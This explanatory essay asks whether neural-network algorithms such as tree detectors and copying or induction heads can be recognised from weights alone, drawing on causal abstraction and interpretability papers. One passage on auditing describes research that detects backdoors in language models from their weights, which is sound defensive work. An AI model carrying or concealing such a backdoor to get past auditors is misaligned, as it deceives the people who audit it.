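# Recognising a known algorithm inside a neural network from its structure alone

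## The tree detector and the question it raises

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets those values through repeated small corrections on examples, so nobody writes down how the network should tell a photograph of a ski resort from one of a beach. Researchers still find parts of trained networks that carry out procedures a person can name, such as detecting curves or trees. They usually find these parts by running the network on many inputs and recording what happens inside it. It is much less clear whether they could recognise the same parts from the network's structure alone, or what doing so would reveal about the training data.

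### Networks, subcircuits and detectors

The elementary part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of f, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units form layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the network's input.

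Networks for images mostly rely on convolutional layers, whose weights form small grids called filters. The network slides each filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The outputs from one filter form a map called a channel. For example, a 3×3 filter with 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight cells around it detects edges. It gives zero on a patch of uniform brightness, because the eight negative cells cancel the centre, and a large value where the brightness changes abruptly. Someone who knows this pattern can recognise the edge detector from its nine weights, without running it on any images.

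Most language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, an attention head computes how much weight to give other positions, then passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions.

Random initialisation sets a network's weights before training by drawing them from a simple probability distribution, often a bell curve whose width keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much between layers. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples drawn from the training distribution. A random network has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights come from a stated distribution instead of from training.

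A subcircuit is a subset of a network's units and connections, considered as a computation in its own right. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out a programme for studying networks in this way, calls it a circuit. A detector is a subcircuit whose output signals that the input has some property, such as containing a tree. Most of the detector's computation happens in the filters of earlier layers, although researchers often use the word "detector" for the single unit that performs the last step.

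Tree detectors exist. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training labels named only scenes, not objects. For each unit, the researchers marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1 per cent, and compared them with the regions where a separate program had located a given kind of object. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either set of regions. They tested every unit against 1,825 concepts and labelled it with the best match. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 classes of object.

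The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When Bau and colleagues forced those four to output zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. So the network relies on such units, but their labels are fairly loose. A unit labelled an airplane detector had an overlap score of only 9 per cent, although a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy on a different set of images. The procedure also needed images at every step.

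### Jenner's example and its footnote

In February 2023 the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner published *Research agenda*, a plan for a theory of how to describe a computation in simplified form while staying faithful to how it works. The tree detector appears in an appendix that compares his plan with the work of John Wentworth, whose account of abstraction relies heavily on probability. Jenner remarks that the inputs a network receives might affect which simplified descriptions of it are good. His example is a network that has a tree-detecting subcircuit but whose inputs are white noise, images in which every pixel takes an independent random value. In that case, he writes, it is much less clear that one should still think of the subcircuit as a meaningful part.

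On photographs, the description "this part detects trees" helps predict when the part will be active and what will follow in later layers. White noise contains no trees, so although the part's activations still vary with chance patterns in the pixels, the description hardly helps predict them. Somebody who had only run the network on noise would have little reason to distinguish these units from their neighbours. White noise is here a reference distribution, a distribution of inputs that someone chooses for analysing a network, whether or not the network was trained on it.

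Jenner then added a counterpoint in a footnote. He has a "fairly strong intuition" that there is still something to say that doesn't depend on the inputs, because "the presence of a tree detector is extremely unlikely in a random network", and finding one strongly suggests that the training distribution contained trees. He should therefore not have to name an input distribution before someone else can call the part interesting.

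The footnote doesn't define a tree detector, specify a distribution for the random network's weights or estimate how unlikely "extremely unlikely" is. Jenner had been working on the agenda for about two months, and he warns near the top that it contains no theorems or experiments. His main text leans against the footnote's intuition, because he expects a theory of approximate descriptions to need a distribution over inputs. In a later post in *ejenner's shortform*, he listed purely conceptual work, done without collaborators or good mentorship, among his mistakes as a researcher. He was judging how a junior researcher should spend time, which leaves open whether the intuition is correct.

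### Three claims that come apart

Jenner's two sentences contain three claims. The recognition claim is that one can identify the part as a tree detector without knowing what inputs the network receives. The rarity claim is that a random network would almost never contain such a part. The training-data claim is that finding the part is good evidence that the training data contained trees. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, although together they read like a single argument.

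Recognition has to rest on structural evidence, meaning the weights and wiring, without running the network on chosen inputs. It can fail even when the detector is there. In one image classifier, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, which they call superposition. The other two claims may well hold for this arrangement, since cars were in the training data and random weights seem unlikely to produce it. But a person who inspected one of those units would probably take it for a dog detector.

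Even in the successful cases in *Zoom In*, the researchers could read the weights between two layers only after they understood what the units at both ends responded to, and much of that understanding came from images. Whether weights can be read also depends on how the network was trained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives evidence that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one by one in transformers with most weights at exactly zero. This is not true of ordinary dense transformers.

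A part can be easy to recognise without being rare in random networks. A 3×3 filter with a positive centre and eight negative neighbours is a crude detector of bright spots. If each weight is positive or negative with equal chance, independently of the others, this pattern of signs has probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so a layer of 512 filters will contain one on average. Random weights can also produce units that respond selectively to something as complicated as a face, as Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They filled the image network AlexNet with random weights 100 times and showed it faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more strongly to faces than to the other images.

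A statistical preference for faces is weaker than what most people mean by a detector, although a simple classifier that read only these units could tell faces from other images. The training-data claim can still hold in a modified form despite this failure of rarity. Baek and colleagues found that the preference became stronger when they trained the networks on a set with added face images, and weaker when the set had almost no faces. An unusually strong preference might therefore be evidence of faces in the training data, even though a weak one is not. Faces in the training data do not guarantee a strong preference, however, because it also weakened after training on the standard ImageNet collection, which includes faces but has no category for them.

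The training-data claim fails most clearly when the weights were never trained. To check their account of how a network detects curves, Olah and colleagues set all the weights in a curve-detecting subcircuit by hand, and the hand-set version behaved much like the learned original. Structure made this way is recognisable, and random weights would be very unlikely to reproduce it, but it did not come from training images.

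It can also fail in a network that has learned everything from data. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used face-detection software and two human raters to remove every image with a face from ImageNet, then trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images. Two channels in the last convolutional layer still responded more strongly to faces than to any of 204 other categories, compared with four channels in a normally trained network. They trained five more networks the same way, and each had one or two such channels. Anyone who concluded from these channels that the training data contained faces would have been wrong. The strength of the response would have been a better guide than its presence, because the channels responded to faces on average 1.29 times as strongly as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in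 the normal network.

A little probability shows where the gap lies. Write D for the event that a network contains a tree detector. The rarity claim concerns P(D | random weights). How far D should raise one's confidence that there were trees in the training data depends on a different quantity:

P(D | trained on data with trees) / P(D | trained on data without trees)

The new odds of trees are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, which does not include P(D | random weights). Suppose tree detectors turned up once in a billion random networks, but nearly as often in networks trained on pictures of coral and lightning as in networks trained on forests. Finding one would then show that something other than chance had shaped the weights, but would be almost no evidence of trees. Jenner's inference therefore also needs the premise that training on data without trees seldom produces a tree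 detector.

That premise has some support. *GAN Dissection* (2018) examined networks that learn to generate pictures, and found units matching stoves and cabinets in a network trained on kitchens, and units matching seats in one trained on conference rooms. The parallel is imperfect, because units in a generator help to draw an object instead of detecting it. Such comparisons also cannot rule out the situation that Xu and colleagues created, in which features learned from other objects happen to combine into a detector for something the network has never seen.

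### Weights without data

The practical interest in this comes largely from auditing, where someone has to judge a model that someone else trained. Companies often publish a model's weights but keep the training data to themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 publicly available variants of the language model Llama-2 7B that people had made by training it further. Methods that study activations need sample inputs, and they find only behaviour that those samples bring out. Zhong and Raghunathan instead subtracted the original model's weights from the variant's and extracted the main directions of change, which corresponded to newly acquired behaviours. Without the training data, they could tell, for example, that the further training of some popular models had emphasised emoji or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For one model, they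 checked their findings against its public training data. This method comes close to putting the training-data claim into practice, although it requires the original model for comparison.

An auditor may also worry about inputs that nobody has tried. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never see the hidden behaviour. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, give this as their reason for training a language model to read the raw weights of another network. They trained their system only on networks with harmless defects, but it could distinguish networks with a standard type of backdoor from clean ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.81 over a wider mix of attacks. The networks it read had only about 2,000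 parameters, and the researchers say the system detects statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism itself.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a more specific result on larger models, though SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium are still small language models. For 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, a statistic computed from the weights ranked a piece of the trigger phrase above everything else in the vocabulary. The method identified a particular item of the training data without running the suspect model or using any data. However, the statistic only has to pick a word from a known list, not recognise a procedure. A tree detector has no such list to rank, and an auditor would first have to decide what pattern of weights counts as detecting trees.

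## What it means for a network to contain an algorithm

Asking whether a network contains a tree detector is a special case of asking whether it carries out a given algorithm. A network's state is a long list of activations, while an algorithm's state may be just a few variables, such as "there is a trunk" and "there is foliage above it". Comparing the two therefore requires an implementation map, a rule that matches parts or states of the network to the algorithm's variables they represent.

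### Two routes to the same state

In *Research agenda*, Jenner describes a computation as a set of memory states and a function s that turns each state into the next one. In a network, a single step might be the calculation of one more unit. An implementation map f translates each network state m into a state of the algorithm, which has its own step function s′. One can let the network take a step and then translate the result, or translate first and then let the algorithm take a step. The network matches the algorithm if both routes always end in the same state:

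f(s(m)) = s′(f(m)) for every m

Mathematicians draw this as a commutative diagram, in which every path between the same two corners gives the same result:

```
algorithm state  ---- s′ ---->  next algorithm state
       ^                                 ^
       | f                               | f
       |                                 |
 network state   ---- s  ---->   next network state
```

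The map usually discards information, so many network states correspond to one algorithm state. If every algorithm state corresponds to at least one network state, then f and s determine s′ completely, so choosing a map also fixes how the algorithm steps.

On its own, the condition is too easy to meet. Jenner points out that it holds for any computation if f leaves every state unchanged, so that the "algorithm" is the whole network again. It also holds if f sends every state to the same point, because both paths through the diagram then end there. A less obvious case is when f sends each state to the computation's final output. This output stays the same throughout the run, so the algorithm's step does nothing. The diagram commutes, but the match doesn't show how the network computes its output. Jenner hopes to exclude such cases by asking for the smallest description that still predicts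 some chosen aspect of the output, and he admits that this is vague.

### Keeping some units or merging them

One common way to get a short description of a large network is to keep a subset of its units, called a subcircuit, and ignore the rest. For a tree detector, the subcircuit might be a trunk unit, a foliage unit and the unit that combines them.

The combining unit probably has other inputs too, and an analyst who discards the units that supply them has to choose replacement values. Suppose the trunk and foliage units together contribute 2 to the combining unit's sum, while the discarded units usually contribute −3. In the full network the sum is −1 and the unit does not fire. If the analyst replaces the discarded values with zero, the sum is 2 and the unit fires. The alternative is to use the values that the discarded units take on other, randomly chosen inputs to the network. Jenner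 thinks this is generally the better choice, but it requires a reference distribution to draw those inputs from. This is one way in which a description that seemed to be only about structure also depends on inputs.

The other way is to merge units into modules. An analyst divides all the units into groups and treats each group as a single node that computes whatever the group computed. For example, an analyst might say that some layers find edges and others combine them into objects. Merging removes nothing, so it needs no replacement values. The modules must still be computable in some order, so two modules can't each depend on the other's result.

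### An AND tree on four bits

Jenner illustrates his framework with logic circuits that output 1 only if all their inputs are 1. For four input bits a, b, c and d, one such circuit is a balanced tree, which computes a∧b (a AND b) and c∧d, then combines the two results with another AND. Another is a chain, which computes a∧b, then combines the result with c, and then with d. Both use three AND gates, and it seems natural to say they run the same algorithm in different shapes.

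Jenner's map for this takes the AND of all the values on the frontier, which is the set of values that later gates still use.

| Progress | Frontier in the balanced tree | Frontier in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| After gate 1 | a∧b, c, d | a∧b, c, d |
| After gate 2 | a∧b, c∧d | a∧b∧c, d |
| After gate 3 | a∧b∧c∧d | a∧b∧c∧d |

Each gate replaces two values with their AND, which doesn't change the AND of the whole frontier. The map therefore gives a∧b∧c∧d in every row for both circuits. Both circuits match the same one-bit algorithm, whose step leaves the bit unchanged.

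If we insert a NOT gate after a∧b in the balanced tree, the diagram no longer commutes. When all four inputs are 1, the frontier's value starts at 1 and is still 1 after the first gate, but it falls to 0 when the NOT gate turns a∧b from 1 into 0. The algorithm's step would have to send 1 to 1 and then 1 to 0, which no function can do.

The same map can also distinguish circuits that compute the same output by different procedures. For example, NOT(NOT a OR NOT b OR NOT c OR NOT d) equals a∧b∧c∧d for every input, but when all inputs are 1, the frontier's value drops to 0 after the first NOT gate, even though the final output is 1.

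On a pure AND tree, the frontier's value always equals the final output, so the frontier map gives the same result as the map that predicts the output. But the frontier map applies one fixed rule and fails on circuits that work in some other way, whereas the output-predicting map cannot fail because it finishes whatever computation it is applied to.

The broken tree also shows why approximate agreement can't be measured without a probability distribution over the inputs. The frontier's value changes at the NOT gate exactly when c and d are both 1, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the match fails in 25 per cent of runs. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.1, it fails in 1 per cent, and with probability 0.9 it fails in 81 per cent. Exact agreement depends only on which inputs are possible, but real networks will hardly ever agree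 exactly with a simple algorithm.

### Swapping values between runs

Part of a network may carry information that the rest of the network never uses. In a network that detects trees, for example, a unit could track whether the picture contains a trunk but have no effect on the output. An observer who only watched activations might mistake that unit for a working part of the detector. To find out, one has to change the unit's value and see whether the output changes.

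Causal abstraction builds such changes into the diagram. It treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. An intervention overrides one variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value, while everything downstream responds as usual. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as an account of what it takes for any system to implement a computation. Their general condition is

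τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ translates states. For each permitted intervention i on the network, ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening, running and translating must give the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not determine where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping group of units and a rule that computes the variable's value from the group's activations. Some units may belong to no variable.

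Geiger and colleagues give a small network as an example. It has four binary inputs, and the algorithm asks whether the first two are equal (call the answer B₁), whether the last two are equal (B₂), and whether these two answers agree. In the network's first layer, two units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and two more do the same for x₃ and x₄. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, and otherwise exactly one of them is 1. The implementation map therefore sets B₁ to "yes" when h₁ = h₂. Later layers compare the two pairs of units, and the map translates an output of zero as "the answers agree".

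The usual way to test such a map is an interchange intervention, which takes the new value from another run of the same network:

1. Choose a base input, say 1, 0, 1, 1, and a source input, say 0, 0, 1, 0.
2. Run the network on the source and record the units that stand for B₁. Here h₁ and h₂ are both 0.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values before continuing. They would otherwise have been 1 and 0.
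4. Do the same to the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

On the base input, the algorithm normally finds that the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so the answers disagree. With B₁ taken from the source, both answers are "yes", so they agree. In the network, all four first-layer units are now zero, so the output is zero, which also means agreement.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs match. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 pairs to check for each variable. In larger networks researchers have to sample, and the sampled inputs both supply the values to swap in and determine how much each success or failure counts.

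### When every network matches

Requiring each variable to have its own units is often too strict, because superposition can spread one variable over several units. Researchers therefore recode a layer's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function φ, and assign variables to those coordinates instead. To intervene, they recode the activations, swap the chosen coordinates, undo the recoding and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's outputs after such swaps agree with the algorithm's.

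This freedom raises an old problem in philosophy. Early accounts of computation required only some mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a program. But if any mapping will do, one can list the states a system passes through and label them with the states of almost any program that runs for the same number of steps. Philosophers call arguments like this triviality arguments, and many concluded from them that implementation needs stricter conditions.

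Interventions alone don't remove the problem. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which a node D₁ computes whether the first two inputs are equal, and a node D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁, and no node records whether the last two inputs are equal. Suppose D₂ is replaced with a new variable that is "yes" when D₁ and D₂ agree. This variable always equals the missing B₂. The relabelling loses no information, and it turns the circuit into the original algorithm, where B₁ and B₂ both affect the output. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a legitimate way of dividing up the same system, given a suitable choice of basic interventions. Finding the algorithm under such a relabelling therefore doesn't show that the original circuit uses D₁.

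Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this goes. If φ can be any invertible function applied layer by layer, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
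- From every layer, each possible output can arise from some setting of the activations.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers on the task.

The match covers all interchange interventions, including combinations of them. The proof builds φ as a very large lookup table. Because there are more real numbers than inputs, φ can recode the activations so that each coordinate identifies the entire input. The table can then supply a variable's value from whichever coordinate is assigned to it. After a swap, the coordinates form a combination that normally never occurs. The inverse of φ must map this combination to some setting of the activations, and the proof chooses one that produces the output the algorithm requires. The table contains the algorithm,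 and it would exist whatever procedure the network used.

A network with random weights fails the fifth assumption because it doesn't solve the task. For random networks, Sutter and colleagues rely on experiments and a separate proof that a transformer with random continuous weights almost surely loses no information about its input. They used a version of the equality task with four-number vectors in place of bits, and trained a flexible non-linear φ on a small random network. The trained φ reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy.

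Another experiment tested language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The trained φ reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though none of these models could do the task.

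The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone can find it. For an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one final step, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent even in a trained network. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, a trained model still matched the algorithm perfectly, but the random model no longer did. For the random model, φ had probably learned facts about particular names instead of a general procedure. Testing on new names is a useful safeguard, but it requires running the network on new inputs, so it is not available to someone who has only the weights.

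### Many explanations for one small network

Even much stricter maps do not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

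They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for subcircuits that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted, then labelled each unit as a logic gate and accepted the labelling if it satisfied the commutative diagram. Starting from the algorithm, they took a formula for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent its intermediate results. They accepted a mapping only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent.

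| Networks | Accepted labellings of subcircuits | Accepted mappings of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 45,543, across 85 subcircuits | 159, for the two formulas tried |
| Another XOR network of the same size | 114,230, across 59 subcircuits | 12, for 4 of 56 formulas |
| Median as hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 units | rises from 38 to 910,000 | rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Average when training without and with noisy inputs | 107,000 and 285,000 | 9.86 and 9.89 |

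In the comparison of network sizes, no network had exactly one accepted labelling, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one accepted mapping. The numbers of accepted labellings and mappings fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest subcircuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

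The larger counts are somewhat inflated. In one subcircuit of the second network, a unit receives two signals. The first is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Two of the listed labellings differ only in whether this unit computes "NOT the first signal" or "neither signal". These gates give different outputs only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0, so no input can distinguish the two labellings.

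The interchange test is much more selective, since it rejected 52 of the 56 formulas. The four that passed are closely related, as all combine "both inputs are 1" with "at least one input is 1", sometimes in negated form. The main example is harder to dismiss, because both formulas tried there passed even though they work differently. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

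Someone who asks only whether a particular algorithm is present may not care that others are present too. But allowing more ways for a network to match an algorithm weakens Jenner's rarity claim, because random weights can then match it in more ways.

### Why not insist on simple maps?

An obvious response to the theorem is to forbid complicated maps, most commonly by requiring φ to be linear, and often just a rotation of the space of activations. This excludes the lookup table. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

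The way networks are built also gives a reason to prefer linear maps. Units compute weighted sums, so the next layer can directly use any variable that a linear map can extract. A non-linear map may perform computation that the network never does. However, some variables do seem to have non-linear codes. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They say that their own results incline them towards linear maps, but that they cannot justify the preference formally.

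Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one unit to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Now rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees and swap one of the new coordinates between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman. Call the gender value g and the number value n. If both subjects are singular, with the same n, undoing the rotation gives

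new n = n + (g of the source − g of the base) / 2

Since n = −0.5 for singular, putting the woman's value into the man's sentence changes n to +0.5, and the model now ranks "are" above "is". The swap makes the model appear to use gender to choose the verb, but the rotation created that connection, in the same way that the idle node D₁ was made to affect the output.

Sutter, Yao and their colleagues found such spurious features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange accuracy under a linear map is therefore evidence that the network contains the algorithm, but not enough to establish it.

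The strictest option is to forbid recoding and assign variables only to individual units. This excludes the 45-degree trick, but it would also miss the car detector that is spread over dog units. Méloux and colleagues also found many explanations even when each gate had to correspond to a single unit. No restriction seems to be right for every network. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by how well it generalises and predicts, which again requires running the network.

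That check is unavailable when the evidence is structural, so the permitted maps must be chosen before the search. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which addresses a related problem, defines the permitted maps as linear ones that do not stretch any vector. This restriction settles what counts as a match, though it doesn't make the match unique. The probability that a random network contains the algorithm is only well defined once the permitted maps are fixed, and a test against random networks could then estimate it. In the experiments with names, a flexible φ matched the random language models perfectly and a linear map did not, so whether the algorithm is absent from random networks depends on the map.

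The same thing happens with the 3×3 bright-spot detector, whose pattern of signs has a 1/512 chance of arising at random. If the positive weight can be in any of the nine cells instead of only the centre, the probability is 9/512, and if the opposite signs also count, it is 18/512, or about 3.5 per cent. Someone who decides which patterns count as a detector only after looking at the filter cannot say which of these figures applies.

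## Reading a known algorithm off the weights

A signature is a measurable pattern that a given algorithm should leave in the weights, such as the bright-spot detector's pattern of signs. Researchers have derived signatures for much larger procedures, such as copying a word, adding numbers on a clock face or computing a cryptographic hash. Even when researchers derive a signature before looking at the network, some other algorithm might produce the same pattern.

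### Curves made of shorter curves

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that contains a family of units responding to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. A unit can detect a long curve by detecting short pieces all along it, each running in roughly the direction of the curve at that point.

This procedure predicts the weights between a unit that detects short curves and one that detects long curves. The weights form a 5×5 grid, one for each relative position. When both units detect the same orientation, the positive weights should lie along a curve, with negative or near-zero weights around them. When they detect opposite orientations, the weights along the curve should be negative. The pattern should also rotate from one long-curve unit to the next, in step with the orientation each detects. Olah and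 colleagues found all of these patterns. To get each grid, they had to multiply the weights of two successive layers, which ignores a non-linear step between them. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

Someone who finds a pattern like this may still be reading too much into it. One way to check is to write the same algorithm into a network by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes doing this for the curve detectors. A small program set about 50,000 weights over five layers, which combined edges into lines, lines into short curves and short curves into long ones. On artificial images of curves, the handmade units responded much like the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations, but they matched them less well on colours and textures. So the proposed algorithm is enough to produce most of the behaviour, though the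 original network could still have a further mechanism in the small weights that nobody has explained. The check also relies on more than structure, because it required running both networks.

Weights can also distinguish between two algorithms that fit the same label. A dog-head detector could respond to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. InceptionV1 instead has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways suppress each other through negative weights, and both connect through positive weights to units that respond to heads facing either way. Someone who knew only which images activated the final units might well have guessed the simpler algorithm.

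This kind of reading fails when units have several meanings. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which of them matter. A unit with several meanings in any layer also makes everything built on it ambiguous, which is a problem for a method that could in principle work without images, by starting from the first layer, whose filters act directly on pixels, and working upwards.

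### Copying heads and their eigenvalues

The units of a transformer are often harder to interpret than those of an image classifier, but in 2021 Elhage and colleagues described each attention head by two matrices. The QK matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV matrix, the product of its output and value weights, determines what information the head passes on from those positions.

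Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer with a single layer of attention heads and nothing else, one can multiply a head's OV matrix by the weights that turn tokens into vectors and the weights that turn vectors into predictions. The resulting table shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so one needs a way to summarise it.

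The simplest algorithm to look for is copying, where attending to a token raises the score of that same token. Elhage and colleagues tested for it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If a head copies, combinations of tokens should mostly keep their direction, so the eigenvalues should be positive.

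Here are three possible heads for a language with only two tokens, "cat" and "dog". Each column shows the effect of attending to one token.

| | Copying head: cat | Copying head: dog | Swapping head: cat | Swapping head: dog | Third head: cat | Third head: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score of "cat" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in score of "dog" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

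The eigenvalues λ of a 2×2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s) solve

λ² − (p + s)λ + (ps − qr) = 0

For the copying head this is λ² − 6λ + 8 = 0, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 2. For the swapping head it is λ² − 2λ − 8 = 0, so the eigenvalues are 4 and −2. The negative eigenvalue correctly distinguishes the swapping head from the copying head. It belongs to the combination "cat minus dog", which the swapping head turns into "dog minus cat".

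The third head has eigenvalues 2 and 1, so it passes the test as well. But it lowers the score of "cat" and raises that of "dog" whichever token it attends to, so it doesn't copy "cat". This can happen because the eigenvalues only constrain the matrix as a whole. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so a large positive entry for one token can outweigh a negative one for another.

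Passing is also weak evidence in such a small example. If the four entries are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, both eigenvalues are positive about 10 per cent of the time. In a large random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common and many are complex numbers, so a strong majority of positive ones is much stronger evidence. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to be copying to a significant degree, which agreed with their inspection of the tables. They also considered inspecting the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own score the most, but did not think any of the three measures fully captured copying.

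### Heads that work together

A two-layer transformer can run an algorithm called induction. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head attends to "Dursley", the token after the earlier "Mrs", and copies it. This depends on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and records at the position of "Dursley" that "Mrs" came before it.

The algorithm predicts that the second head's QK matrix reads from the directions into which the first head's OV matrix writes. Elhage and colleagues measured this with a composition score:

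‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. The heads that scored highly with a previous-token head also had mostly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying step. This is an independent piece of evidence, because a high composition score doesn't require positive eigenvalues. To confirm the behaviour, the researchers ran the model on random tokens repeated several times, where ordinary knowledge of which words follow each other is useless.

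A software error initially made the structure look cleaner than it was. The code multiplied some matrices in the wrong order, which happened to pick out induction and filter out other kinds of composition. After correcting the error, Elhage and colleagues still found the main connection, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The correct score has problems too. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that a few directions with large weights can dominate it, and that common ways of simplifying the weights before analysis change it substantially. Their alternative ignores the size of the weights and compares only the directions that two heads can write to and read from. For two sets of m directions, represented by matrices U and U′ whose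 columns are perpendicular and have length 1, the score is

PK = ‖UᵀU′‖²

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to m for complete overlap. If the two sets share three directions and the rest are perpendicular, the score is 3. In the small language model GPT-2, each head has 64 directions in a space of 768, so two randomly chosen sets would score 64²/768, or about 5.3, on average.

In a two-layer model, the new score was high only for the two pairs that joined a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for just one of these pairs and relatively high for many other pairs. In GPT-2, the two scores rank the pairs of heads similarly overall, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either score, however, the correlations lie between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from selecting pairs that are high on at least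 one score, but an analyst who looks only at the strongest connections will still see a different diagram depending on the score.

Yamagiwa and colleagues consider their diagram better partly because it connects more heads with known roles in one language task. Other researchers had discovered those roles by running the model. When the new measure compares what one head writes with the information a later head passes on, only one of the 20 strongest connections joins two heads with known roles, and Yamagiwa and colleagues find this result hard to interpret.

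### From "France" to "Paris"

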